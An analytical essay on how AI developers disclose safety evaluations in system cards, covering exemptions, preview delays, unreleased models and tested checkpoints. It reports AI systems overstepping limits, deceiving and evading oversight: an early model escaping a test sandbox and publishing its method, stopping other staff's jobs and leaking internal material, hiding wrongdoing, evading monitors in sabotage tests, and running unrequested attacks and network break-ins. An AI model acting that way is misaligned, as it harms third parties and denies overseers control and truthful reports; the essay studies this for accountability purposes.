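Google made a more precise version of this argument in December 2025. It relied on Gemini 3 Pro's dangerous-capability results for Gemini 3 Flash because Flash was "less capable than Gemini 3 Pro". Unlike OpenAI with GPT-4.1, Google still published a card and tested Flash's behavior, including its responses to harmful requests and its safety for children.

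Flash's lower overall ranking doesn't guarantee that it's weaker in every risk area. Suppose Pro scores 70 in each of five areas, while Flash scores 60 in four of them and 85 in coding. Flash's average is lower, at 65, but Pro's results would understate Flash's coding ability by 15 points.

Something like this happened on a smaller scale with Gemini 3 Flash. Google's launch post, *Gemini 3 Flash*, reported that the model scored 78% on SWE-bench Verified, outperforming Gemini 3 Pro. 9to5Google (2025) named three more benchmarks where Flash did better: the image test MMMU Pro, and Toolathlon and MCP Atlas, which test how well a model uses software tools. Flash did worse on Humanity's Last Exam, with 33.7% against 37.5%. So the smaller model did worse on a test of knowledge but was at least as good at writing code and using tools, which are the skills an attacker would want in a hacking assistant.

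This matters more in cybersecurity than in biology and chemistry because Google sets its alert thresholds below the critical levels as a safety buffer. In biology and chemistry, Gemini 3 Pro was below the alert threshold, so Flash could have been somewhat better than Pro and still stayed below the critical level. In cybersecurity, Google DeepMind had already found that Pro met the alert threshold, so the exemption depended on Flash being no better than Pro at cyberattacks, and Google published no cyber result for Flash.

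Google seems to have noticed the problem. *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (Google DeepMind, 2026), published in May, reports that Google ran extra cyber tests because earlier models had reached the alert threshold, and found the model below the critical level. It no longer calls the Flash model less capable, but claims that 3.5 Flash has no meaningful new capabilities or "material increases in performance" over Gemini 3.1 Pro on the risks in Google's framework. This argument is better because it concerns the risks themselves, but it is harder for outsiders to check. Anyone can look up a general ranking, but Google didn't publish the assessments behind the new claim.

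The gap between the benchmarks and Google's claim had widened by July. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), published that month, still described Gemini 3.1 Pro as Google's "most generally capable model" and relied on that model's results for everything except cybersecurity. Yet 3.6 Flash beat 3.1 Pro on every benchmark in the card. It scored 49% against 12% on DeepSWE, which tests long software projects, and 63.9% against 42.6% on MLE-Bench, which tests machine learning engineering.

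The MLE-Bench result is especially relevant because AI research is one of the risks in Google's framework. A gain of 21 points looks like a material increase in that area. Google could reply that engineering exercises are a long way from automating research, and that it had left out the abstract reasoning tests where 3.1 Pro had beaten 3.5 Flash. Both points are reasonable, but a reader can't weigh them without a score for 3.6 Flash on the tests Google uses for this risk.

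A full evaluation of the next model gives some idea of whether Google was right. In August, Google ran all of its dangerous-capability tests on Gemini 3.7 Flash, which it had built on 3.6 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the model could complete individual coding tasks but couldn't link them into a research project without human help, and that it stayed below the alert threshold for AI research. 3.6 Flash was weaker on most benchmarks, so it was probably below that threshold too.

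In biology and chemistry, 3.7 Flash reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons, which Gemini 3.1 Pro had not. Some of Google's experts got accurate, usable information from the model for every stage of both attack scenarios they tried. Google still placed the model below the critical level because it gave only modest help on average and experts had to steer it explicitly to get certain details.

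Google's models crossed this alert threshold sometime between February and August. In the meantime, the company released 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, relying on 3.1 Pro's results. Nobody outside Google can tell whether either model had already crossed the threshold. On LABBench2, a set of biology research tasks, 3.6 Flash scored 76.1% and 3.7 Flash scored 82.1%, a fairly small gain. Google also revised its framework in April, which may have changed the threshold.

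The buffer worked in that no model is known to have reached the critical level. Google had also strengthened its safeguards against weapons misuse for 3.6 Flash. But because of the exemption, the public learned about the higher biological risk only when Google next ran the full tests.

The most questionable use of this reason so far came in September, with Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). Google relied on the results for 3.7 Flash, which had reached the alert thresholds for both weapons and cybersecurity. The buffer rule couldn't justify this exemption, because it applies only when the tested model is *below* the alert threshold. Google instead cited its own finding that 3.8 Flash was no more capable than 3.7 Flash in the relevant risk areas, but published no numbers to support it. Google had reported extra cyber tests for 3.5 and 3.6 Flash but reported none for 3.8 Flash, although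 it advertised the new model's gains in software engineering.

A reader of the 3.8 Flash card could easily miss this. Google writes that 3.7 Flash reached no critical capability level and no "tracked" level, a second set for less extreme harm, but it doesn't mention the two alert thresholds. For weapons, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* distinguishes the two sets of levels only by using "significant" harm for tracked levels and "severe" harm for critical levels. Google doesn't explain how to tell significant harm from severe harm.

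The exemption may still be justified. Google's list of cards dates 3.7 Flash to 13 August and 3.8 Flash to 2 September, and a model is unlikely to become much more dangerous in 20 days of further work. A short table comparing the two models on the cyber challenges would have been enough to show that 3.8 Flash was not much more dangerous.

### "Still a preview"

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and claimed that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Although the public could use the model from the start, Google called it experimental and then a preview, and put off its full technical report until general availability, when it would declare the model finished.

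| Date (2025) | What Google published |
|---|---|
| Late March | The model, with no card |
| 2 April | A statement to Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming" |
| 16 April | A short card with no dangerous-capability results |
| 9 May | An updated card with dangerous-capability results |
| Late June | A longer technical report |

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) listed tests under Google's safety framework among the evaluations the company had run, but didn't give the results. Google promised a report on dangerous capabilities "soon".

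That report contained the most important safety finding about Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 9 May, about six weeks after people started using the model, Google DeepMind disclosed that it had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google concluded that its models might reach the critical level in the foreseeable future, and planned to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

Google had some grounds for releasing the model before publishing these results. Its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level, and the later results supported this. That is a reason to think the release was safe, but it doesn't explain why the public had to wait for the evidence.

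A better argument for waiting is that a preview may change. Google released a new version of 2.5 Pro on 6 May, three days before it updated the card, and repeated only some of the cyber tests on it. Google's measurements changed too. In April, it reported that the March version produced forbidden text 3.6 percentage points less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro. In May, after improving the test, it reported a difference of 7.0 points for the same version. Early results can clearly be rough, but Google handled this sensibly in the May card by giving the two versions separate columns and explaining that it had changed the tests, and it could have done the same from the first day.

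In August 2025, 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking the safety commitments it made at the Seoul summit in 2024. They called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" and complained that the first card had no substantive detail about outside testing. According to Nolan, they asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, with the dates. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had examined Gemini 2.5.

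The lawmakers' first request addresses the main point in dispute, which is what "deployment" means. If it means general availability, Google was early, since it published its results before the model was finished, but if it means public access, Google was weeks late. Public access is the better definition for safety purposes, because an attacker can misuse a preview as easily as a finished product. The preview label is a reasonable ground for waiting only when a developer limits access to a small group of testers who understand what they are being given.

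A model labelled a preview can already be in wide public use. On 17 December 2025, Google released Gemini 3 Flash, part of its next generation of models, to developers "in preview" and made it the default model in the Gemini app for users worldwide. Google published the card the same day, so it no longer needed to give preview status as a reason for not having one.

OpenAI had a similar delay with Deep Research, a product that searches the web and writes long reports. Nolan and Kahn noted that it published the system card weeks after releasing the product in early 2025. The first customers therefore had to judge the product's risks without the card. A product like this can bring new risks even if its model is familiar, because the web pages it reads may contain hidden instructions.

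A delay of a few weeks has become more serious as releases have sped up. The first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro took about three weeks. If Google had taken that long with Gemini 3.7 Flash, the card would have come out after 3.8 Flash had replaced the model.

Outsiders can usually see when a model became available, but it is harder to find out when its first card was published. Google DeepMind gives a single "published or updated" date for each card. For Gemini 2.5 Pro that date is 27 June 2025, although there were versions of the card in April and May. Readers can't tell from the entry for Gemini 4 Argon whether Google first published the card on 13 October 2026 or only revised it then. Listing each card's first publication date as well would remove this ambiguity.

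### "Only a small update"

A short card can be reasonable for a small update. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-5 models with GPT-5.1, for instance, it published an addendum with new baseline safety results and referred readers to the GPT-5 card for the safeguards, which it said were largely the same. Readers need both documents, but the purpose of each is clear.

Google's references run much further back. Someone who wants to know what data Google used to train Gemini 3.8 Flash will find that it is based on 3.7 Flash, and that more information is in the card for that model. The 3.7 Flash card refers them to 3.6 Flash, which refers them to 3.5 Flash, then to 3 Flash, and finally to Gemini 3 Pro. (In the 3 Flash card, the sentence about training data mentions "Gemini 3 Pro Image", a different model, presumably left over from another card.)

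The chain ends at two paragraphs from November 2025. In them, Google DeepMind lists the training data as public web documents, code, images, audio and video, along with licensed data, data from users of Google's products, and text generated by AI. Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge stopped in January 2025, but 3.8 Flash has some knowledge up to March 2026, four months after Google wrote that description. The categories may well still be right, but Google must have added data that it hadn't collected by then, and none of the five later cards explains what it added.

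The chain also leads to Google's list of forbidden content and its rules on acceptable use, and it works better for documents like these, which don't change much. Reprinting them in every card would be pointless, although a direct link would save the reader five steps.

Google retests the model's conduct for each update but reports only the change from the previous model. The table below gives these changes in percentage points, and negative numbers are improvements. It also gives the source of each card's dangerous-capability results.

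| Card | Compared with | Forbidden text | Forbidden text, other languages | Unjustified refusals | Dangerous-capability results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Flash | 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | +0.1 | −10.4 | From 3 Pro |
| 3.5 Flash | 3 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 | +0.8 | From 3.1 Pro, with extra cyber tests |
| 3.6 Flash | 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 | +0.25 | From 3.1 Pro, with extra cyber tests |
| 3.7 Flash | 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | +0.84 | Its own |
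| 3.8 Flash | 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | +1.1 | From 3.7 Flash |

None of these cards gives the rate at which a model breaks the rules. A drop of 3.9 points could mean that violations fell from 5% to 1.1% or from 40% to 36.1%, and the difference would matter a great deal to a business. Readers also can't add up the column, because Google keeps revising its tests and warns that results from different cards aren't directly comparable.

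Small changes can also accumulate. Unjustified refusals rose in four updates in a row, by about three points in total if the figures could be added, and Google described them as low each time. In other languages, 3.8 Flash lost nearly all of 3.6 Flash's gain, which Google called a slight regression. If each update can be up to m points worse than the last without anyone treating the change as important, a model can be n × m points worse after n updates.

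Developers can prevent this by comparing every update with the last model that went through the full tests. Google did this for dangerous capabilities when it measured both 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash against 3.1 Pro. It could do the same for conduct by retesting the old model with its current tests and publishing both models' rates.

A small change in the version number can also come with a large change in the model, as it did between Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.7 Flash came out within a month of 3.6 Flash and scored 65.3% on DeepSWE, up from 48.6%. Google ran full dangerous-capability evaluations on both 3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash, even though their cards refer readers elsewhere for training data and much else. For more detail on 3.1 Pro's evaluations and safeguards, Google DeepMind referred readers to its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, written before 3.1 Pro existed, but it published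 a new safety report for 3.7 Flash.

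## Models that are used or tested but not released

The reasons so far concern models that the public could already use. Developers also run models that customers can't buy, and a developer that publishes cards only at launch will describe these late or not at all. How much it leaves out depends on who can use the model and what happens to it next:

| Situation | Who can use the model | When a launch-day card covers it | Example |
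|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Employees and the agents they run | Never, unless the developer later releases it | OpenAI's unnamed mathematics model |
| Shared with selected partners | Employees and chosen organisations | Only if the developer counts limited access as a release | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Awaiting release | Employees and testers | At launch, after internal use has begun | GPT-6 Astra before 3 September 2026 |
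| Cancelled | Possibly employees | Never | GPT-6.1 Astra |

OpenAI has promised to publish its findings with each frontier model release. If a model does so badly on safety tests that OpenAI cancels it, the promise doesn't require the company to publish anything about it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to partners that maintain important software, for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) was the company's first for a model it wasn't making generally available. Anthropic held the model back mainly because of its skill at cyberattacks. In testing, Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. It scored 83% on CyberGym, which measures how well a model can reproduce known flaws in real software, compared with 67% for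 Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic withheld the model, though it notes that its safety framework didn't require this. It still published a card to document the model and learn from it while preparing the next generation for general release. The card is about 245 pages long and even covers political bias, which matters little to a security team looking for software flaws.

Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, so Anthropic spent 24 hours checking it for misalignment before letting staff use it widely, the first time the company had run such a check. The model passed, and staff began using an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the card came out.

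Anthropic then saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one, the model put internal technical material on a public web page against the wishes of the employee it was working for. In another, an employee asked it to stop one evaluation job, and it stopped every similar job that other staff were running. In a test, an early version was told to break out of a closed environment. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked.

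Anthropic admits that it didn't know how risky these versions were when it first used them. Its automated tests had trouble imitating long sessions on a networked computer, which is where this behaviour occurred. Some of the behaviour was also very rare. Anthropic found clear cases of the model covering up wrongdoing in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts. Even at exactly one in a million, 10,000 test sessions would have only about a 1% chance of including a case. A card that leaves out internal use therefore omits evidence that a developer may be able to get only by using the model at scale.

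The card is a good precedent, but Anthropic published it after staff and some outside pilot users had worked with the riskier early versions. Publishing it was also largely Anthropic's choice. The company says its policy is to publish a card with each major release, so a model used only internally wouldn't have needed one.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which covers a newer model, refers readers to a joint card for that model and Claude Fable 5.2. It still warns that making models as capable as Mythos Preview generally available "comes with risks".

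### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI told the public quite a lot about Astra before releasing it:

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI made public |
|---|---|
| 1 August | Ten mathematical results from an internal version |
| 7 August | A warning that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities |
| 18 August | A post on how it was pacing development in response |
| 1 September | The Critical designation, with some test results and planned safeguards |
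| 3 September | The model and its system card |

The first of these, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, was closer to an advertisement than a safety disclosure. It presented solutions to problems that had been open for at least a decade. In a post of the same title on his software blog, Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't revealed how many problems it had tried without success.

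The warning on 7 August was more useful. OpenAI told Axios first, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was pausing internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) then described work on safeguards at every stage of training. On 1 September, OpenAI disclosed that Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company wouldn't give a release date. OpenAI launched the model two days after the disclosure. Outsiders therefore had almost four weeks' notice of a possible problem, but only two days' notice of the confirmed rating before the launch.

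The system card has a short section on internal deployment. OpenAI encrypts saved versions of Astra, restricts who can reach them, and monitors all use of the model with tools. The monitoring system alerts staff who can stop a task. An Astra model has to pass an alignment evaluation and spend time in restricted use before employees in general can use it as a coding agent. OpenAI paused any work that didn't comply with these rules.

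These are sensible rules, but OpenAI's section gives neither the date when employees first used Astra nor any incidents from their use. Anthropic gave both for Mythos Preview. OpenAI's section describes the safeguards but not how often they were needed or whether they worked, though the card gives some evidence elsewhere. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misconduct by Astra about half as often as by GPT-5.6 Sol. But when testers told Astra to carry out certain sabotage tasks, it could sometimes evade the internal monitors.

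Three days after the launch, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave figures for how the August restrictions had affected research. In the week after 7 August, the computing power that staff assigned to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. The amount assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that the total fell by about 2%. Restricting one model may move the work to another, and a card about a single named model won't show this.

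OpenAI has revised the Astra card since launch, adding a caution on 9 September that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that AISI then tested Astra in simulated environments and found it more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers. OpenAI had found Astra better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both results can be right because the tests differed, but readers with only OpenAI's results would have had too favourable an impression.

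### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, and in some tests it didn't accurately disclose its actions.

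Mint adds that the model had improved on "model laziness", its tendency to slack off on hard tasks. OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and keeping it from doing anything unsafe or unauthorised. Other developers are presumably also training persistent agents, so they would benefit from knowing how OpenAI noticed the problem. But the Journal's report didn't name the two safety evaluations on which the model had done worse, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

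Jain deserves credit for giving real reasons, which few companies do when they cancel a product. But the public knows only that some results got worse, not whether they dropped by one point or 30.

It is unclear from the press accounts whether OpenAI's staff still use GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said the bar is particularly high for models that OpenAI releases to users. This suggests that OpenAI could consider a model good enough for internal work even if it doesn't meet that bar.

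### The mathematics model

OpenAI has often introduced unreleased models by publicizing their mathematical work. It announced an Olympiad result in July 2025, and in February 2026 OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented an internal model's attempts at ten research problems. Anthropic has done something similar, and Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) mentions an unreleased research version among the systems behind recent advances.

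The most important case came on 8 September, when OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claimed to answer the famous question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026). OpenAI described the model behind them as "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026).

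According to the OpenAI timeline quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), the agents finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the company launched the first of them. They must therefore have been running on 3 September, when OpenAI published the safety results for Astra, its best public model. The agents were thousands of copies of a stronger model.

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, or about 11 for each family of publishable results. This was better than the August announcement because readers could see how many problems the model had tried. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI also released computer-checkable versions of many proofs and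 summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the families.

Before OpenAI published solutions to math problems from an unreleased model, an independent panel of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind such results (Business Standard, *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*). OpenAI followed this only in part. It left out the prompts and the computing time for each problem (Engadget, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*) and didn't name the model (International Business Times Australia, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that people should treat claims about a single agent solving problems in one go as unverified until they can use the model to replicate them.

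This material includes no safety results. A correct proof shows that the model is very good at mathematics, but outsiders can't infer from it whether the model has reached Critical in cybersecurity or stays within its instructions. Because the model is unnamed, they can't even be sure that the September and October results came from the same version.

They also can't look up basic facts about its training. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had spent almost a year on closely related work with Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic. They had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. According to the statement that Willison quotes, Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether the model had trained on those sessions and got no answer. That doesn't show that it had, but the question is reasonable because cards normally describe training data at least in outline.

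Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the October papers the next day because of a sign error and that 14 others needed revision. About 42% of the main results had a computer-checkable proof.

On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results and published the model's output for two of them. The third is a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics underlying particle physics. OpenAI is keeping it private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes growing irritation among mathematicians at this sort of secrecy. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct, which is a decent reason to wait, but it would have been better to delay the announcement too. OpenAI says it is working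 to release the model responsibly but has given no date.

### Reasons to disclose

The best reason for disclosure is that a model can do harm before anyone outside the company can use it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity evaluation, with no customer involved, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training, and it later paused some training for two weeks. It says Astra played no part in the incident.

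OpenAI also reports that, in later tests, the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. This means that the agents were running with weaker protection than the public products. A system card that covered only the public products would have missed the risk that led to the break-in.

Rai mentions a later incident in which an experimental OpenAI model accessed an Australian health system's database. In another, on 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to train offline reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and the training run ended about two and a half hours later. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 25 September and said the model was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

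Outsiders also need time to prepare. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, the people who maintain that software should hear about it before similar models become common. Anthropic gave some of them a head start by sharing Mythos Preview with them, and it warned everyone else through the system card. OpenAI's 7 August warning about Astra partly served the same purpose without revealing anything an attacker could use.

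Secrecy also gives developers private knowledge of how fast AI is advancing. Willison quoted a researcher who said in 2025 that people at a frontier lab "usually know where frontier capabilities are months before anyone else". This knowledge is valuable to governments deciding whether to regulate, and probably to investors. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to list on the stock market.

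OpenAI accepts much of this argument. In *Research acceleration*, it says the public needs to understand how the most capable systems are developing inside the companies, and that disclosing incidents and safeguards is not enough. It reported, for example, that its research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from agents for every workday of human labour. It also thinks the law should require companies to track publicly how close they are to AI that improves itself.

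### Reasons to hold back

Competitors might learn from a detailed card which training methods worked and when to expect the next product. That is a good reason to withhold a model's architecture or training recipe, but a much weaker reason to withhold how often the model exceeded its authority, since that information would mostly help competitors make their own models safer.

Security is a more serious concern, because a description of an unreleased model's cyber skills could encourage attempts to steal its weights, and details of the monitoring could help someone evade it. During testing, Astra found two previously unknown flaws in browser software, and OpenAI said it was reporting them to the maintainers. Publishing details of the flaws before a fix was available would have been reckless. The rating and the kinds of safeguard in place are far less sensitive, and OpenAI published both before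 Astra's release.

Results from unfinished models can also mislead. The released version of o3 did worse on ARC-AGI than the preview OpenAI had shown earlier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. Early versions of Mythos Preview behaved worse than the final one, so their results would have made the final model look worse than it was. A developer that publishes results for an unfinished model should therefore date them and identify the version. Early results are still the right ones for judging internal use, because employees are using the early version.

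Documenting unreleased models also takes safety staff away from testing. A laboratory may train dozens of versions in a year, and nobody would write or read a 245-page card for each. This rules out a full card for every checkpoint, but the Astra section on internal deployment is only three paragraphs long, and adding a start date and a list of serious incidents would have taken perhaps a page.

### Between a full card and silence

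A developer could report confidentially to a government, which would tell officials about a powerful model early without informing competitors or thieves. Some of this already happens. Anthropic let government organisations test Mythos Preview before it published the card, OpenAI has promised to work with governments and safety institutes on models like Astra, and California requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use. But the public has to trust officials to understand the reports and act on them. A confidential report also does little for a software maintainer or another laboratory that could have learned from the problems it describes.

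Another option is to publish after a delay. If the delay is counted from when staff begin using the model widely, rather than from release, a cancelled model still gets a report. Under a 60-day limit counted this way, Anthropic would have been on time with Mythos Preview, which took 42 days. OpenAI was running thousands of agents with the mathematics model by early September, so it would have owed a report by about the end of October. It would also have owed one on GPT-6.1 Astra by late November at the latest if staff had been using that model widely before the company shelved it. The rule would have made the most difference for these two OpenAI models, which are the ones the public knows least about.

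The delay can't be very long, however. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first warning about it. A report published a year later would be too late to help anyone prepare.

Anthropic publishes periodic Risk Reports, which cover all its current models and assess the overall risk after safeguards. Between reports, a new model's system card explains how the model changes the latest report's conclusions. This division makes sense because much of the risk depends on things that models share, such as security and monitoring. A report covering all models would also show whether restrictions on one had moved work to another. In August 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic said that a pause on its most capable models wouldn't be necessary if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Publishing the reasoning for such a decision lets others dispute it.

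Under its policy as described in the Mythos card, Anthropic must publish an update between periodic reports if it *releases* a model significantly more capable than those in the last report. If it keeps such a model internal, the public may have to wait for the next report. Changing "release" to "release or begin using widely" would close most of this gap.

Finally, outside evaluators could work inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment. Embedded evaluators could look at early versions, internal incidents and cancelled models without publishing anything sensitive. They could also check whether a developer's summary is fair, which readers can't do from the card alone.

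Evaluators may hesitate to report bad news if the developer chooses them, pays them and can end their access. To be useful, they would need access from the start of internal use and the right to publish their conclusions after the developer has had a chance to remove trade secrets and security details. An evaluator with that access and that right could have told the public how much worse GPT-6.1 Astra had become and whether OpenAI's staff were still using it.

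## Which version was tested, and what it is compared with

Even a system card published on launch day may report results for a version of the model that customers can't use. Outside testers often get a pre-release checkpoint, and tests for dangerous capabilities usually run without some of the product's safeguards. The older models used for comparison may also have changed since they launched. Developers have good reasons for most of this, but readers can easily draw the wrong conclusion if they don't know which version produced a score.

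### Tested checkpoints and released models

Outside testers need access before release, when the developer may still be changing the model. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, two weeks before launch. It used two pre-release checkpoints, which OpenAI says "differ slightly" from the model it released. SecureBio planned to repeat the tests on the released model and report any differences.

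The difference probably matters little for SecureBio's main finding about capability. The later checkpoint scored at or near the top in tests of expert knowledge and beat all the human experts' scores, and a few last adjustments are unlikely to have removed that knowledge. SecureBio also found that the checkpoints usually answered high-risk requests with brief, general guidance. This finding is less secure, because a late round of safety training could make a model either stricter or looser.

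The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) received a "representative launch checkpoint", which should behave much like the released model, and another checkpoint with reduced refusals. The launch checkpoint can show what an ordinary user would get from the model itself, while the other can show what the model knows when the released version would decline to answer. In CAISI's expert-led cyber tests, people used the launch checkpoint and switched to the other one when it refused. This imitates an attacker who has a jailbreak, but it probably overstates what the attacker could do, because a jailbreak can make a model less capable.

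Reduced refusals also made CAISI's biology comparison fairer. CAISI found no sign that GPT-5.5 had broadly greater capabilities relevant to national security than the helpful-only version of GPT-5. If the GPT-5.5 it tested had still refused requests, the refusals could have hidden an improvement.

OpenAI doesn't explain how it decided that a checkpoint was representative. It could send the same 400 prompts to the checkpoint and the released model, then publish both refusal rates. If both rates were around 90%, the margin of error on the difference would be about four percentage points. This comparison would miss a small change, but it would detect one large enough to make a tester's report misleading.

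Early checkpoints can also reveal a flawed test. OpenAI didn't tell models that only one of the five designs in its protein-binding test would bind. It reports that some interim checkpoints inferred this from a setting in the test environment whose name included "single_true". This was one reason OpenAI retired the test. Astra scored 0%, so its score alone would not have revealed the flaw.

### What refusals do to a capability score

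Counting refusals as mistakes understates the risk, because an attacker with a jailbreak might still get the answers.

The treatment of refusals made a large difference to Astra's result on the tacit-knowledge test in biology. Astra scored 63.33% on the 60 questions, and 90% when OpenAI counted refusals and partial answers as correct. These figures imply 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or partial answers, and 6 mistakes. With c correct answers and r refusals out of n questions, a tester can calculate the score in three ways:

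| Treatment of refusals | Formula | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | c / n | 63.3% |
| Leave them out | c / (n − r) | 86.4% |
| Count them as correct | (c + r) / n | 90.0% |

OpenAI publishes the highest and lowest of these figures, while SecureBio leaves refusals out of its own virology scores. Leaving them out means assuming that the model would have done as well on the questions it refused as on those it answered, though the refused questions may be the hardest or most dangerous ones. The expert baseline of 80% falls between the highest and lowest figures, so whether Astra exceeds it depends on the method used.

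A helpful-only version removes most of this guesswork because it answers the questions. OpenAI used one in several tests of whether Astra had reached the Critical level in biology, since these tests cover subjects that OpenAI trains its ordinary models to refuse.

But a helpful-only version isn't always better at the task. In a test of predicting how mutations would affect a human protein, ordinary Astra scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35. In a test of predicting which animals' cells certain coronaviruses can enter, the ordinary version scored 0.42 and the helpful-only version 0.45. The extra training may have reduced some capability, or these differences may be noise. OpenAI was right to publish both versions' scores, and all four were well below its thresholds of 0.60 and 0.75.

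### Tests with the filters switched off

Filters are separate software, so switching them off doesn't stop the model itself from refusing. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 without its biology filters, and a high refusal rate still limited what it could learn from one set of tasks. For Astra, SecureBio used several versions, including two with safeguards:

| Version of Astra | What SecureBio measured | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
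|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release checkpoint | Knowledge of human pathogens, leaving out refusals | 65.9% | 66.5% |
| Helpful-only checkpoint | Rebuilding biological AI models from papers, as a share of published performance | 83% | 69% |
| Safeguarded configuration | Harmful requests refused | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Safeguarded configuration | Harmless requests allowed | 95.3% | 99% |

These results had to come from more than one version, because a helpful-only checkpoint can't be used to test whether customers will run into refusals, and strong safeguards in a product can mask what the model is able to do.

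The UK's AISI switches off developers' cyber filters to measure "what these models can genuinely do". It cautions that its test conditions don't reflect how the public accesses the models.

That caution applies to AISI's finding about Astra's simulated attacks on software suppliers, published on 28 September 2026. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), AISI tested a pre-release version without OpenAI's cyber filters. Astra completed an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its assignment, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

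These figures measure what the model tends to do without the public product's safeguards. They don't show how often a customer's agent would complete such an attack, because the public product has cyber filters and a monitor that can pause an agent that exceeds its instructions. But OpenAI warns that the monitor may miss bad behaviour or act too late, so a high rate without safeguards is still worrying. A card should ideally give the rate both with and without them.

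Tests like these carry risks. In July 2026, AISI ran agents with their filters off and live internet access, and its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The agents had permission to attack only simulated networks. OpenAI reports that AISI identified 19 events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another laboratory's models. These events are a good reason to limit who runs such tests and where.

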